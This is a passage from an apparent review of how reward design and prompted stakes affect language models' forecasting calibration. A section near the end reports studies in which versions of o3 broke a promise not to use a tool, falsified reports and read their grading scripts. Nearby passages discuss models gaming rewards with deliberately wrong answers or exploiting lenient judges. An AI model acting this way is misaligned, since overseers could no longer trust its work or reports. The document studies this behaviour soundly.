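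The division also removes information about how much better one answer was than another. Suppose seven of eight answers say 70%, the eighth says 71%, and inflation does reach 4%. The rewards are almost equal, at −0.0900 and −0.0841, but after the division the 71% answer has an advantage of 2.47 and each of the others has −0.35. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that the advantages are the same for any gap between one better answer and seven equal ones, so they would not change if seven answers had said 0% and one had said 100%.

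This matters less when the only possible rewards are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Among groups of eight answers that include both right and wrong ones, the largest possible standard deviation is then only 1.51 times the smallest. In the training runs that *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examines, dividing by the standard deviation enlarged the updates on hard questions by only about 17% more than those on easy ones. Brier scores can be arbitrarily close together, so the division can enlarge their differences far more. *Anchoring Values in Temporal and Group Dimensions for Flow Matching Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example from a different kind of generative model, where the standard deviation fell to 0.0008. Dividing by 0.0008 multiplies every difference by 1,250.

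If the small differences are mostly noise, the division enlarges that noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in GRPO's updates is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) concludes that the division helps when rewards are reliable and does harm when they are noisy and close together. Forecasting rewards can easily be both noisy and close together, because a single outcome is a noisy guide to a probability and a trained model's answers to one question may differ by only a few points.

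### Why the division favours overconfidence

The 71% answer beats the others when inflation reaches 4%, which happens 70% of the time, and its advantage is then +2.47. Otherwise it loses, and its advantage is −2.47. Its average advantage is therefore 0.7 × 2.47 − 0.3 × 2.47 = +0.99, so training pushes the model strongly towards 71%, although 70% is correct. Without the division, its average advantage is about −0.0001, which pushes the model very slightly away from 71%. The Brier score normally discourages exaggerated forecasts because their rare large losses outweigh their frequent small gains, but the division makes the losses and gains the same size.

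*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers per question, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. This resembles the single-prize contest, in which the forecaster who believed 80% did better by reporting more than 90%. The higher of two reports usually wins if the event is more likely than not.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) analyses this problem for yes-or-no events, and Ye and colleagues extend the analysis to questions with several possible outcomes. In large groups, the division changes the probabilities that training aims for. The new target for each outcome is its true chance divided by the standard deviation of the rewards when that outcome occurs, rescaled so that the targets add up to 1.

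For a yes-or-no event, this leads to a simple formula. Suppose the true chance is p and the model's answers lie close to q. Under the Brier score, their rewards are spread out in proportion to 1 − q if the event happens and to q if it doesn't. Training therefore aims for a probability whose odds are

[p / (1 − p)] × [q / (1 − q)].

If a model correctly says 70%, its odds are 7 to 3. Multiplying these by the true odds, also 7 to 3, gives 49 to 9, or 84%. Once the model says 84%, the target becomes 93%, and it keeps moving towards 100%. The logarithmic score gives the same formula because the two standard deviations have the same ratio. Bereket and Leskovec found severe overconfidence in models trained this way. With more than two outcomes, Ye and colleagues show that the distortion can also flatten the probabilities or shift them from one outcome to another.

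In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) compare GRPO with two popular alternatives. DAPO discards groups whose standard deviation is zero, since the model learns nothing from answers with equal rewards. Dr. GRPO, proposed by Liu and colleagues, drops the division by the standard deviation. They had a different objection to the division, that it gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model.

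Removing the division from GRPO makes the update depend on the reward scale again, but Adam can then cancel most of that effect. Without the division, GRPO is nearly the same as an older method that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, for groups of eight, the two differ only in scale, by a factor of 8/7.

A developer can also divide all the advantages in a large batch of questions by one number, which removes the scale without equalising every group. The advantages keep their relative sizes, so a gap of 0.0059 stays much smaller than a gap of 1. Because the batch is large, one outcome barely affects that number, so the push towards overconfidence should largely disappear.

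*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends GRPO's division as a way to adapt the step size to each question. Its analysis assumes that each question has one correct answer, as in mathematics. The argument doesn't easily extend to forecasting, where the same evidence can precede either outcome.

### A penalty for drifting from the starting model

Developers sometimes want a model to improve without changing too much, so they subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities for its answers have moved from those of the starting model. The program then maximises

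average reward − β × KL divergence.

Write π₀(y) for the starting model's probability of giving answer y, π(y) for the trained model's probability, and r(y) for the average reward of that answer. The objective is the sum over all answers of π(y)[r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y))]. *Learning When to Think* (2026) finds the best π by setting the derivative to zero while keeping the probabilities' sum at 1. This gives

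r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) = a constant,

and rearranging it gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the starting model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the formula is the same whether the rewards come from human preferences or from automatic checks.

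The formula for the best policy depends only on the ratio of the reward to the penalty's weight, β. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) notes that a developer can absorb β into the reward, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the best policy as dividing β by ten. With this penalty, the scale of the reward therefore changes the best policy as well as the speed of training.

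In the inflation example, the 70% answer earns 0.04 more on average than the 90% answer. If β is also 0.04 and the starting model gives the two answers equally often, the ideal trained model gives the 70% answer exp(0.04/0.04), or about 2.7, times as often as the 90% answer. The table shows how this ratio changes with the reward scale. The last column gives the trained model's most common report if the starting model can report any percentage and its reports follow a bell curve centred on 90%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

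| Rewards multiplied by | Preference for 70% over 90% | Most common report, starting near 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 to 1 | 89% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 83% |
| 10 | about 22,000 to 1 | 73% |

A starting model that tends to forecast 90% is like the economist whose employer liked high forecasts. In both cases, something other than accuracy favours a particular report, and a larger reward for accuracy counters that influence more strongly, which brings the report closer to the truth. In this example, no positive scale brings the model's report all the way to 70%.

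The penalty also leaves some scatter in the model's reports. If the starting model had no preference among percentages, the ideal trained model's reports would form a bell curve around the truth with a standard deviation of √(β/2c). At β = 0.04, the standard deviation is 14 percentage points for c = 1 and 4.5 points for c = 10.

Many training runs use a much smaller penalty or none at all. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty is most useful when the rewards come from a model of human preferences, because that model becomes unreliable as the trained model's answers drift from those the preference model learned from. A program that checks answers against facts doesn't have this weakness. Bereket and Leskovec set β at 0.001 in their biology experiment. At that value, a gap of 0.04 gives a preference of more than 10¹⁷ to 1, and the scatter under a Brier reward falls to about 2 points.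 A tenfold increase in the reward would then make little practical difference.

Adam doesn't cancel c here, because c multiplies the reward but not the penalty and so changes the balance between them. GRPO does cancel c, because it divides the rewards by their spread before adding the penalty. The developer can then adjust the balance only through β, although the division also shifts it whenever the spread of rewards changes.

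Some other methods train a model to copy its own sampled actions, giving each one a weight that grows exponentially with its advantage. According to *AWLS* (2026), which applies such a method to robots, small advantages give every action nearly the same weight, while large ones can give a single action almost all the weight. The paper therefore rescales the advantages to run from 0 to 1 before computing the weights.

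### When a reward has several parts

Reward weight can change the best policy even when reward scale can't. Suppose a model has to answer a question and state its confidence in the answer. It earns 1 point for a correct answer, minus λ times the Brier score of its confidence. If it reports its confidence honestly, an answer with chance p of being correct earns an average of

p − λp(1 − p).

A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, the trick mentioned earlier, earns exactly zero at any weight. The table compares this with honest attempts.

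| Chance that the answer is correct | λ = 1/3 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.50 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 75% | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At λ = 1 the formula reduces to p², so an answer that is more likely to be right always earns more. At λ = 4, a model with a 50% chance of being right loses half a point on average if it gives its best answer, and would do better to give an answer it knows is wrong, which earns zero. Multiplying the whole reward by 100 turns −0.5 into −50 and leaves zero unchanged, so a larger scale can't correct a badly chosen λ.

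*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that rewards of this form always favour the better answer only if λ is at most 1. Above that, giving up is the best policy whenever p is below 1 − 1/λ, which is 50% at λ = 2 and 75% at λ = 4. Accuracy fell in some of the paper's training runs at λ = 2.

The proof in *Beyond Binary Rewards* also covers other scoring rules, provided the reward for correctness is at least as large as the greatest extra penalty a correct answer could bring over a wrong one at the same stated confidence. That extra penalty is at most 1 for the Brier score but has no limit for the logarithmic score, so no finite reward for correctness is always enough. With equal weights on correctness and the logarithmic score, a model does better by giving up whenever its chance of being right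 is below about 65%. Tan and colleagues avoid this by limiting stated confidence to between roughly 0.5% and 99.5% and reducing the weight on the logarithmic score to about 0.19.

Even a safe weight involves a trade-off between rewarding correct answers and rewarding honest confidence. At λ = 1, replacing an answer that has no chance of being right with one that has a 10% chance adds only 0.01 to the average reward. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) tries λ = 1/3 to strengthen the incentive to be correct, and the same improvement then adds 0.07. But this also reduces the penalty for misreporting confidence to a third of its size at λ = 1.

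A model that must forecast a named event can't get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer, because it doesn't choose the event. Other parts of the reward can still compete with accuracy. Ye and colleagues add a penalty for badly formatted answers, and prove that it leaves the best forecasts unchanged as long as the model can be accurate and follow the format at the same time. By contrast, if the model were rewarded for pleasing users with confident predictions, a more accurate forecast might earn less of that reward.

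### Wealth, wages and training settings

The mathematics of training has no equivalent of wealth. A loss of 0.4 has the same weight whatever the model earned on earlier questions, so training does not reward shifting forecasts toward 50% to limit losses. Multiplying a proper reward by ten therefore creates no pull toward 50% like the one in Ouagadougou, and GRPO's division pushes yes-or-no forecasts away from 50%.

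A model also has no hourly wage. If the reward depends only on accuracy, training favours any extra reasoning that improves the average score, however small the improvement or long the reasoning. Developers can introduce something like a wage by penalising long answers. If 2,000 words of reasoning would improve a model's expected Brier score by 0.09, as the hour of study did for the economist, the reasoning is worthwhile only when the penalty is less than 0.045 per thousand words. Increasing only the accuracy reward would make the reasoning more worthwhile, as a larger k does for the economist, but multiplying the reward and the penalty by the same factor would not change whether it is worthwhile.

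GRPO's division can upset this balance too. If all eight answers give the same forecast, their rewards differ only because of the length penalty, and the division scales those differences up to full size even if the penalty is one millionth of a point per word. *The Overthinker's DIET* (2025) shows that when a combined reward is divided this way, the chosen weight doesn't properly control the strength of the penalty. Both it and *GDPO* (2026) normalise each part separately before adding them. That makes the weights more meaningful, but dividing a Brier reward by its own group's standard deviation would still favour overconfidence.

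A person offered a larger payment can decide, before doing any work, to spend an hour on the question. A model in training can't respond to the reward scale this way, because the program applies the reward only after the model has answered. Training can make careful research more common only if the model already does some of it and the answers that used it score better. Liu and colleagues make the same point about mathematics, where the program has nothing to reinforce if the model never produces a correct solution. If none of the eight answers to the inflation question uses the latest price data, multiplying their rewards by 1,000 won't teach the model to look it up.

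## Training experiments: models rewarded for accurate probabilities

In theory, multiplying a model's whole reward by a constant makes little difference in most training runs, but changing the reward's shape or the weights of its parts affects what the model learns to report. Training experiments provide good evidence about shape, some evidence about weights and only indirect evidence about scale.

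### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Developers usually train models to reason by giving them a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this kind of grading is one reason models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

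If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, a blind guess at a birthday earns about 0.003 points on average, because it is right about one time in 365. Kalai and colleagues prove that "I don't know" is never the best response under this grading, whatever the model believes. Raising the reward for a right answer to 1,000 points raises the guess's average to about 2.7 points and leaves "I don't know" at zero.

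Changing the shape of the reward solves the problem. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), then answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. For t = 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. Answering with an 80% chance of being right then scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average, which is worse than "I don't know", while answering with a 95% chance gains half a point. Multiplying all the points by 100 would leave the threshold at 90%.

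This argument rests on mathematics and a review of ten popular tests of language models, not on a training experiment. Nine of the ten tests gave no credit for answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues also trace many of the errors to an earlier stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate text, so right-or-wrong grading may do more to preserve the habit of guessing than to create it.

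A penalty with a threshold can show only whether the model's confidence is above or below that threshold. Training a model to state a probability requires a reward that depends on the number it states. *SanSi* (2026) subtracts the probability the model gave its chosen answer from the reward. If the model gives an option a 90% chance and that option is right 70% of the time, choosing it earns an average of 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so training lowers that probability. The average update matches the one for half the Brier score, apart from a scale factor that depends on how many answers the program samples. In three runs, the average calibration gap was 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064, compared with 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 after supervised training, and accuracy was about the same.

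### Adding a Brier score for confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* directly compares reward shapes. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from two paragraphs to answer. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. One version received a point for each right answer, and another received the same reward minus the Brier score of its stated confidence. Training used GRPO without the division by the standard deviation and without a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

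The table shows the results on HotpotQA questions with all the necessary paragraphs, and the averages for six other tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Reward in training | Right answers, HotpotQA | Calibration gap, HotpotQA | Right answers, other tests | Calibration gap, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
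| Right or wrong, with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Right or wrong, with logarithmic score | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |
| Brier score alone | 0% | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 |

After right-or-wrong training, the calibration gap was what you would expect from a model that always reported 100% confidence. Such a model would have a gap of 0.37 if 63% of its answers were right and 0.46 if 54% were. The gap on HotpotQA shrank during this training, but only because more answers were right. It grew on the other tests, where accuracy barely changed.

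Adding the Brier score almost eliminated the gap on HotpotQA. Accuracy was 0.9 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a test of 1,000 questions. On unfamiliar tests, the gap was less than half as large as after right-or-wrong training, but stated confidence was still off by an average of 21 percentage points. The method also narrowed the gap for two other models on HotpotQA. It was 0.09 instead of 0.38 for OLMo-2, and 0.23 instead of 0.36 for Qwen3-8B.

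The reward affected the gap more than the instructions did. Telling the right-or-wrong model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its gap only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the Brier-trained model had a gap of 0.09 even when told to skip this analysis. A version that earned half a point for saying "I don't know" still had a gap of 0.31 when the researchers later asked it to give its confidence as a number.

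In the last row of the table, the model had nothing to gain from being right, and it gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, as the theory predicts. The logarithmic score should also encourage this on hard questions. In a small experiment, the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. It learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time under the logarithmic score, whereas under the Brier score it kept guessing and was right 34% of the time.

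The logarithmic version didn't collapse like this on HotpotQA, even though many of its answers were uncertain. One possible reason is that the instructions in the small experiment told the model it could give the invalid answer. On HotpotQA, the model had to discover that option by itself and may never have found it, even if it would have earned more reward.

### Confidence in an answer that cannot change

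Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, prevented the trick by fixing the answer first. Meta's Llama-3-8B answered trivia questions and then rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers trained only the rating, using a logarithmic score scaled to run from −1 to 1 and an older training method, proximal policy optimization (PPO). The calibration gap fell from 0.346 to 0.023, and accuracy stayed at 63%.

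This result is better evidence about honesty than most, because the answers were fixed and training could improve only the reported confidence. The researchers also trained a probe, a small program that predicts from a network's internal activity whether an answer is right. They measured how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% for random ratings. The figure was 59% for the original model's stated confidence, 82% for the probe and 86% for the trained model's stated confidence. So the network contained information about its likely errors that its original ratings did not reflect, and training with a modest numerical reward led it to use much of that information in its ratings.

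However, the probe learned from thousands of answers marked right or wrong, so it may have picked up which kinds of question are hard without the original model having anything like a belief about them. The improvement also transferred unevenly. After training, the gap fell from 0.448 to 0.115 on medical exam questions but barely changed on common-sense questions, going from 0.282 to 0.293.

### Scores based on real events

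The models in these experiments rated answers to questions whose answers were already known. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the group that compared five scoring rules, trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to forecast events. The model received questions from Polymarket and news headlines from before each forecast. Its reward was minus the Brier score, or −1 if its answer contained no readable probability. The first runs used 10,000 questions, and later runs added 100,000 program-generated ones.

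The table gives results for 1,265 later questions. The "average" method, ReMax, subtracts a learned baseline from each reward and does not divide by the standard deviation. Its score here comes from combining seven forecasts per question.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| After GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| After ReMax, average of seven forecasts | 0.190 | 0.062 |
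| OpenAI's o1, a much larger model of the time | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training improved both scores, but the market remained far ahead. Better calibration probably explains only a small part of the gain. If the calibration gap is similar at all levels of confidence, it adds roughly its square to the Brier score. On that assumption, narrowing the gap from 0.089 to 0.054 accounts for about 0.005 of the 0.023 gained by GRPO without the division. The rest must come from better separation of likely and unlikely events, less random scatter or fewer unusable answers. The reward therefore seems to have improved how the model used the headlines, which is a form of care, as well as how it reported its conclusions.

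The model could not learn to do better research, because the researchers had chosen the headlines beforehand. According to *FutureWorld* (2026), Jeen and colleagues also did the research before training, then trained a 120-billion-parameter model with a Brier reward on about 10,000 resolved questions. They reported notable gains on Metaculus questions. *FutureWorld* itself trains the search for information and uses questions that are still open. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) also trains the search, using about 2,100 Polymarket questions and a reward of one minus the Brier score. Both designs make searches that lead to better forecasts more common, so the reward can encourage the kind of care that the theory of payment is mainly about.

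A model also cannot have read the answer to a question that is still open. Xu and colleagues warn that resolved questions may appear in a model's pretraining data, and recommend testing forecasters on events that were unresolved during training.

### What these runs show about size and weight

Turtel and colleagues ran GRPO with and without the division by the standard deviation, keeping the other settings the same. With the division, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it. Many of the forecasts made with the division were exactly 0% or 100%. This fits the theory that the division pushes yes-or-no forecasts towards certainty. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of scale, because the division changes the differences on each question by a different factor.

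For one task, in which a question could have several right answers, Bani-Harouni and colleagues multiplied the reward by five to spread it out, and the calibration gap fell from 0.532 to 0.082. But their main results include no run without the multiplier, so its contribution is unknown. PPO normally trains a second network to predict rewards, which makes it more likely than GRPO to be sensitive to the scale of those rewards.

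Neither study isolates the effect of reward size, but both show that a reward can improve forecasts without being large. Turtel's main reward deducted one point for the worst possible forecast, and training with it improved the model's forecasts.

Scale can still matter if part of the reward stays fixed. Suppose Turtel and colleagues had multiplied the Brier score by ten but kept the penalty for an unreadable answer at −1. An honest forecast of 50% would then earn an average of −2.5, so the model would do better to give an unreadable answer. The same would be true of any honest forecast between about 11% and 89%. *GPU Forecasters* (2026), which trains a model to predict how fast a program will run, gives unreadable answers zero and adds one point to the score of every readable answer. The added point doesn't change which forecast scores best, but it keeps the average reward for an honest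 forecast above zero, so the model has a reason to give a readable answer.

The evidence about weights is more direct. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on about 50,000 forecasting questions that called for a written answer and a confidence level. With a reward based on the Brier score alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples, because correct guesses made with low confidence earned too little reward to reinforce guessing. Adding a point for each correct answer gave the best results on both of the paper's measures.

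A model can therefore have too little or too much reason to guess on hard questions. For yes-or-no events, which the model can't avoid in this way, the paper used only the Brier score.

Training also doesn't reliably correct problems that the reward doesn't measure. After Turtel and colleagues removed the division, the model's forecasts were less extreme, but some of its reasoning switched between English and Chinese or broke down into fragments. Adding penalties for nonsense and missing explanations reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

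### Honest forecasts and score-seeking

A model may give calibrated forecasts because training has made it report what the evidence supports, or because it works out what its grader will score well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model need not cheat. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that considers cheating on a programming test, decides the grader would probably catch it, and solves the problem properly.

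Under a proper scoring rule, a reward-seeking forecaster would make the same forecasts as an honest one. If the evidence supports 70%, reporting 70% has the best expected score. The two can be told apart only when the grader rewards something other than what users or developers want.

Højmark and colleagues created such conflicts for saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They wrote thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents, and trained copies of each version on them. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another learned the reverse. Both were then given a programming task that they could finish by using a file-editing tool, but they had to promise a supervisor not to use it.

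An early version of o3 broke its promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

The researchers also tested harmless style choices, such as whether the model used single or double quotation marks in its code. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions of the model followed the grader's preference more often on average. The increase was clear in two of the four main sets but smaller and less certain in the other two.

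None of these tasks involved forecasting, and users never received these versions of o3. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the finding with Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and found no such effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seeking.

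*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a toy model to show how a trait can spread without earning any reward itself. Only an answer's quality affects the reward in the model, but a trait that tends to accompany good answers also becomes more common. For example, if forecasts that mention the grader score 0.04 better on average, training will make such mentions more common, whatever the reason for the difference. Multiplying the reward can change the speed of this process but not its direction. A trait that appears in no answers can't spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more or less common.

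*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. One possible reason is that thinking about the grader could help with almost any task, unlike a trick that works on only one. In the paper's toy model, reward-seeking takes over if training is varied enough, even if it is very rare at first.

If this is right, a model trained only on yes-or-no forecasts under one scoring rule has little to gain from thinking about its grader, while a general model that learns forecasting alongside thousands of other tasks has more to gain. But specialist forecasting models usually start as general models, so they may already have the habit of thinking about their grader.

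### When a judge grades the forecast

Events can take months to settle, so some developers grade a forecaster's work before the outcome is known. *FutureWorld* describes a system from UniPat AI that scores the forecasting process against a list of criteria (a rubric), and objects that this ties the reward less directly to accuracy. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) also uses rubric rewards when training on 680 questions.

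Suppose the evidence supports a 70% probability for a forecast about inflation, but the judge's number is 55%. If half the reward is minus the Brier score and half is minus the squared distance from the judge's number, the report with the highest expected reward is 62.5%. Multiplying the whole reward by 100 doesn't change that. To bring the report within one percentage point of 70%, the Brier score needs at least 14 times the weight of the judge's number. People have the same incentive to shift their forecasts when a survey pays them for matching the experts.

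Some versions of o3 looked for their grading scripts and read them. A model that does this could also learn which arguments a judge likes, even if the judge never states a number. Kalai and colleagues warn that language models used as graders sometimes mark confident wrong answers as right. A forecaster that learned to exploit this error would receive a high reward for sounding certain, and the problem would become visible only once the outcomes were known.

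Rewarding consistency has a related weakness. Ye and colleagues let their forecasting model keep a notebook and based part of its reward on whether the notebook matched its forecast. This discourages the model from writing 70% in its notes and reporting 55%. But the model can also earn this reward by changing its notes instead of its forecast, which makes the notebook weaker evidence of what the model would otherwise have concluded.

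Researchers could test a trained forecaster by adapting the method of Højmark and colleagues. One copy would learn that the grader rewards closeness to the market price and that users want the most accurate forecast, and another copy would learn the reverse. Both would then forecast events where the evidence clearly contradicts the market price. If the first copy stayed closer to the market price than the second, its accuracy in ordinary training would be a poor guide to its honesty under a different grader.

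## Prompting experiments: models told that something is at stake

Without retraining a model, a user can add a sentence to the inflation question that promises $1,000 for an accurate forecast or threatens to shut the model down after a bad one. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues tested whether such sentences work in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (2025). They quote Google's co-founder Sergey Brin as saying that "models tend to do better if you threaten them".

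### Tips and threats

Meincke and colleagues tested five models on 198 PhD-level science questions and 100 engineering questions, all multiple-choice. Each model answered every question 25 times under each of nine prompts. One prompt was plain, and two offered a tip for a correct answer, either $1,000 or a trillion dollars. Others threatened to punch the model, kick a puppy or report the model to HR.

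Neither the tips nor the threats had a meaningful overall effect. The tips offered were $1,000 and $1 trillion, a far wider range than any experimenter could afford to test on people.

The few clear effects seem to have come from the wording. One prompt told the model that it needed money for its mother's cancer treatment and would earn $1 billion for good work. This raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on the engineering questions by almost 10 percentage points but didn't notably improve the other models' scores. A fake email threatening a shutdown lowered the scores of two Gemini models because they often discussed the email instead of answering the question.

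Accuracy on some questions rose or fell by up to 36 points, but many of these changes may be noise. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 25 answers will typically differ by about 14 points by chance, and the study made thousands of such comparisons.

These results may not carry over to forecasting, because an exam question has a right answer that a model either can or can't work out. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues tested 38 prompts on four models, using 100 questions about events in December 2024, after the training data of all four models ended. The table compares six of the prompts with a plain prompt that asked only for a probability. A positive change in the Brier score means worse forecasts.

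| Added to the plain request | Change in Brier score | Average distance of forecasts from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 13.4 points |
| A tip of up to $100 | +0.006 | 16.0 points |
| A note that the Brier score will measure accuracy | +0.006 | 14.8 points |
| A plea that the forecast matters personally and professionally | +0.004 | 14.2 points |
| "This is very important to my career" | +0.004 | 13.4 points |
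| Advice to start from how often similar events happen | −0.011 | 15.9 points |
| Instructions to update a starting probability step by step | +0.030 | 19.9 points |

Only the last of these prompts differed significantly from the plain request in the main analysis, and it made forecasts worse. The four prompts about stakes or scoring showed no sign of a benefit, and the estimates are precise enough that an improvement of more than about 0.01 is unlikely. In a simpler analysis, the advice about similar events improved forecasts by about 0.016. A useful method may help more than a larger reward, as with the business owners who looked at their past sales. These models are now old, and none was built to reason at length before answering, so newer ones could respond differently.

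The tip favored extreme forecasts over honest ones. The prompt promised $100 for "a perfect forecast (0% or 100%)", falling by $2 per percentage point to nothing at 50%. Read literally, the tip doesn't depend on what happens, so a model could collect $100 every time by forecasting 0% or 100%. Even if the prompt is taken to mean that only forecasts on the correct side of 50% earn the tip, a model whose estimate is 70% has an expected tip of $28 for forecasting 70% and $70 for forecasting 100%.

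When promised a $100 tip for exaggerating, the models made their forecasts more extreme by an average of 2.6 points. Maximizing the tip would have meant forecasting 0% or 100%, so the promise barely affected honesty. It may have had no effect at all, because some prompts that never mentioned money made forecasts even more extreme.

### A betting game with invented money

A prompt can create a stake in ways other than promising money. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, gave models a budget to bet. Six models first answered 100 questions in mathematics and logic, such as whether 9,835,109 is a prime number. Three other models, Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking, then predicted which answers were correct. They saw each question and a short description of the six unnamed models, but not the answers.

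Each predictor went through all 100 questions three times in each of two conditions. The questions came in four rounds of 25, and after each round the predictor learned which answers had been correct. In the control condition, the prompt described the predictor as a careful forecaster and asked for a yes or no on each answer. In the betting condition, the prompt described it as an expert gambler with 1,000,000 units of "LLMCoin", a currency Todasco invented. It also had to bet between 1 and 100,000 coins on each prediction at even odds. Its total bets in a round could not exceed its balance, and it learned its new balance after each round.

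| Round | Accuracy without bets | Accuracy with bets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.4% | 75.3% |
| 2 | 74.7% | 79.1% |
| 3 | 80.0% | 84.4% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 87.2% |
| All | 79.1% | 81.5% |

The overall gain of 2.4 points was not statistically significant (p = .089). With nine runs per condition, the 95% confidence interval extends from a loss of about 0.3 points to a gain of about 5.1. The models with bets improved significantly more between the first round and the last than those without (12.0 points compared with 2.9), but part of that difference comes from their poor start. In the first round, before any feedback, they were 4.1 points less accurate than the models without bets, so the betting prompt didn't improve their initial judgement.

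The predictors probably learned mainly which answering models were usually right. Four of the six answering models were right at least 90% of the time, while the other two were right only 22% and 38% of the time. Someone who always predicted success for the four strong models and failure for the two weak ones would have been correct 86% of the time without reading a question. Three of the betting runs, one by Qwen and two by Mistral, had the same accuracies in each of the last three rounds (80.0%, 88.0% and 89.3%), which would be unlikely unless all three had settled on nearly the same rule.

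Todasco suggests that a falling balance may be a more noticeable signal of error than the word "wrong". This is plausible, but the two prompts also gave the model different roles, goals and answer formats. Every betting run started with the same balance, so the experiment doesn't test whether a larger stake would have helped more.

### What the size of a bet reveals

The more interesting result is that large bets were much more likely to be right.

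| Coins bet | Number of bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 74% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 99% |

A model's "yes" looks the same whether its evidence supports 55% or 95%. The size of a bet can show the difference, even if the prospect of winning coins doesn't make the model try harder.

Suppose a bettor has 1,000 coins and can make one bet at even odds. If she values money by its logarithm, as the economist did earlier, her best bet is (2p − 1) × 1,000 coins, where p is her chance of being right. That is 100 coins at 55%, 500 at 75% and 900 at 95%. A risk-neutral bettor would stake as much as possible in all three cases, so her bet would show only which side she favoured. Risk aversion therefore makes the size of a bet more informative, even though it distorts reports under a scoring rule.

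Even a risk-neutral bettor has to choose where to put her money when many bets share one budget. In Todasco's first round, she would have placed the maximum of 100,000 coins on the ten predictions she was surest of and about one coin on nearly all the others. The models spread their coins much more evenly.

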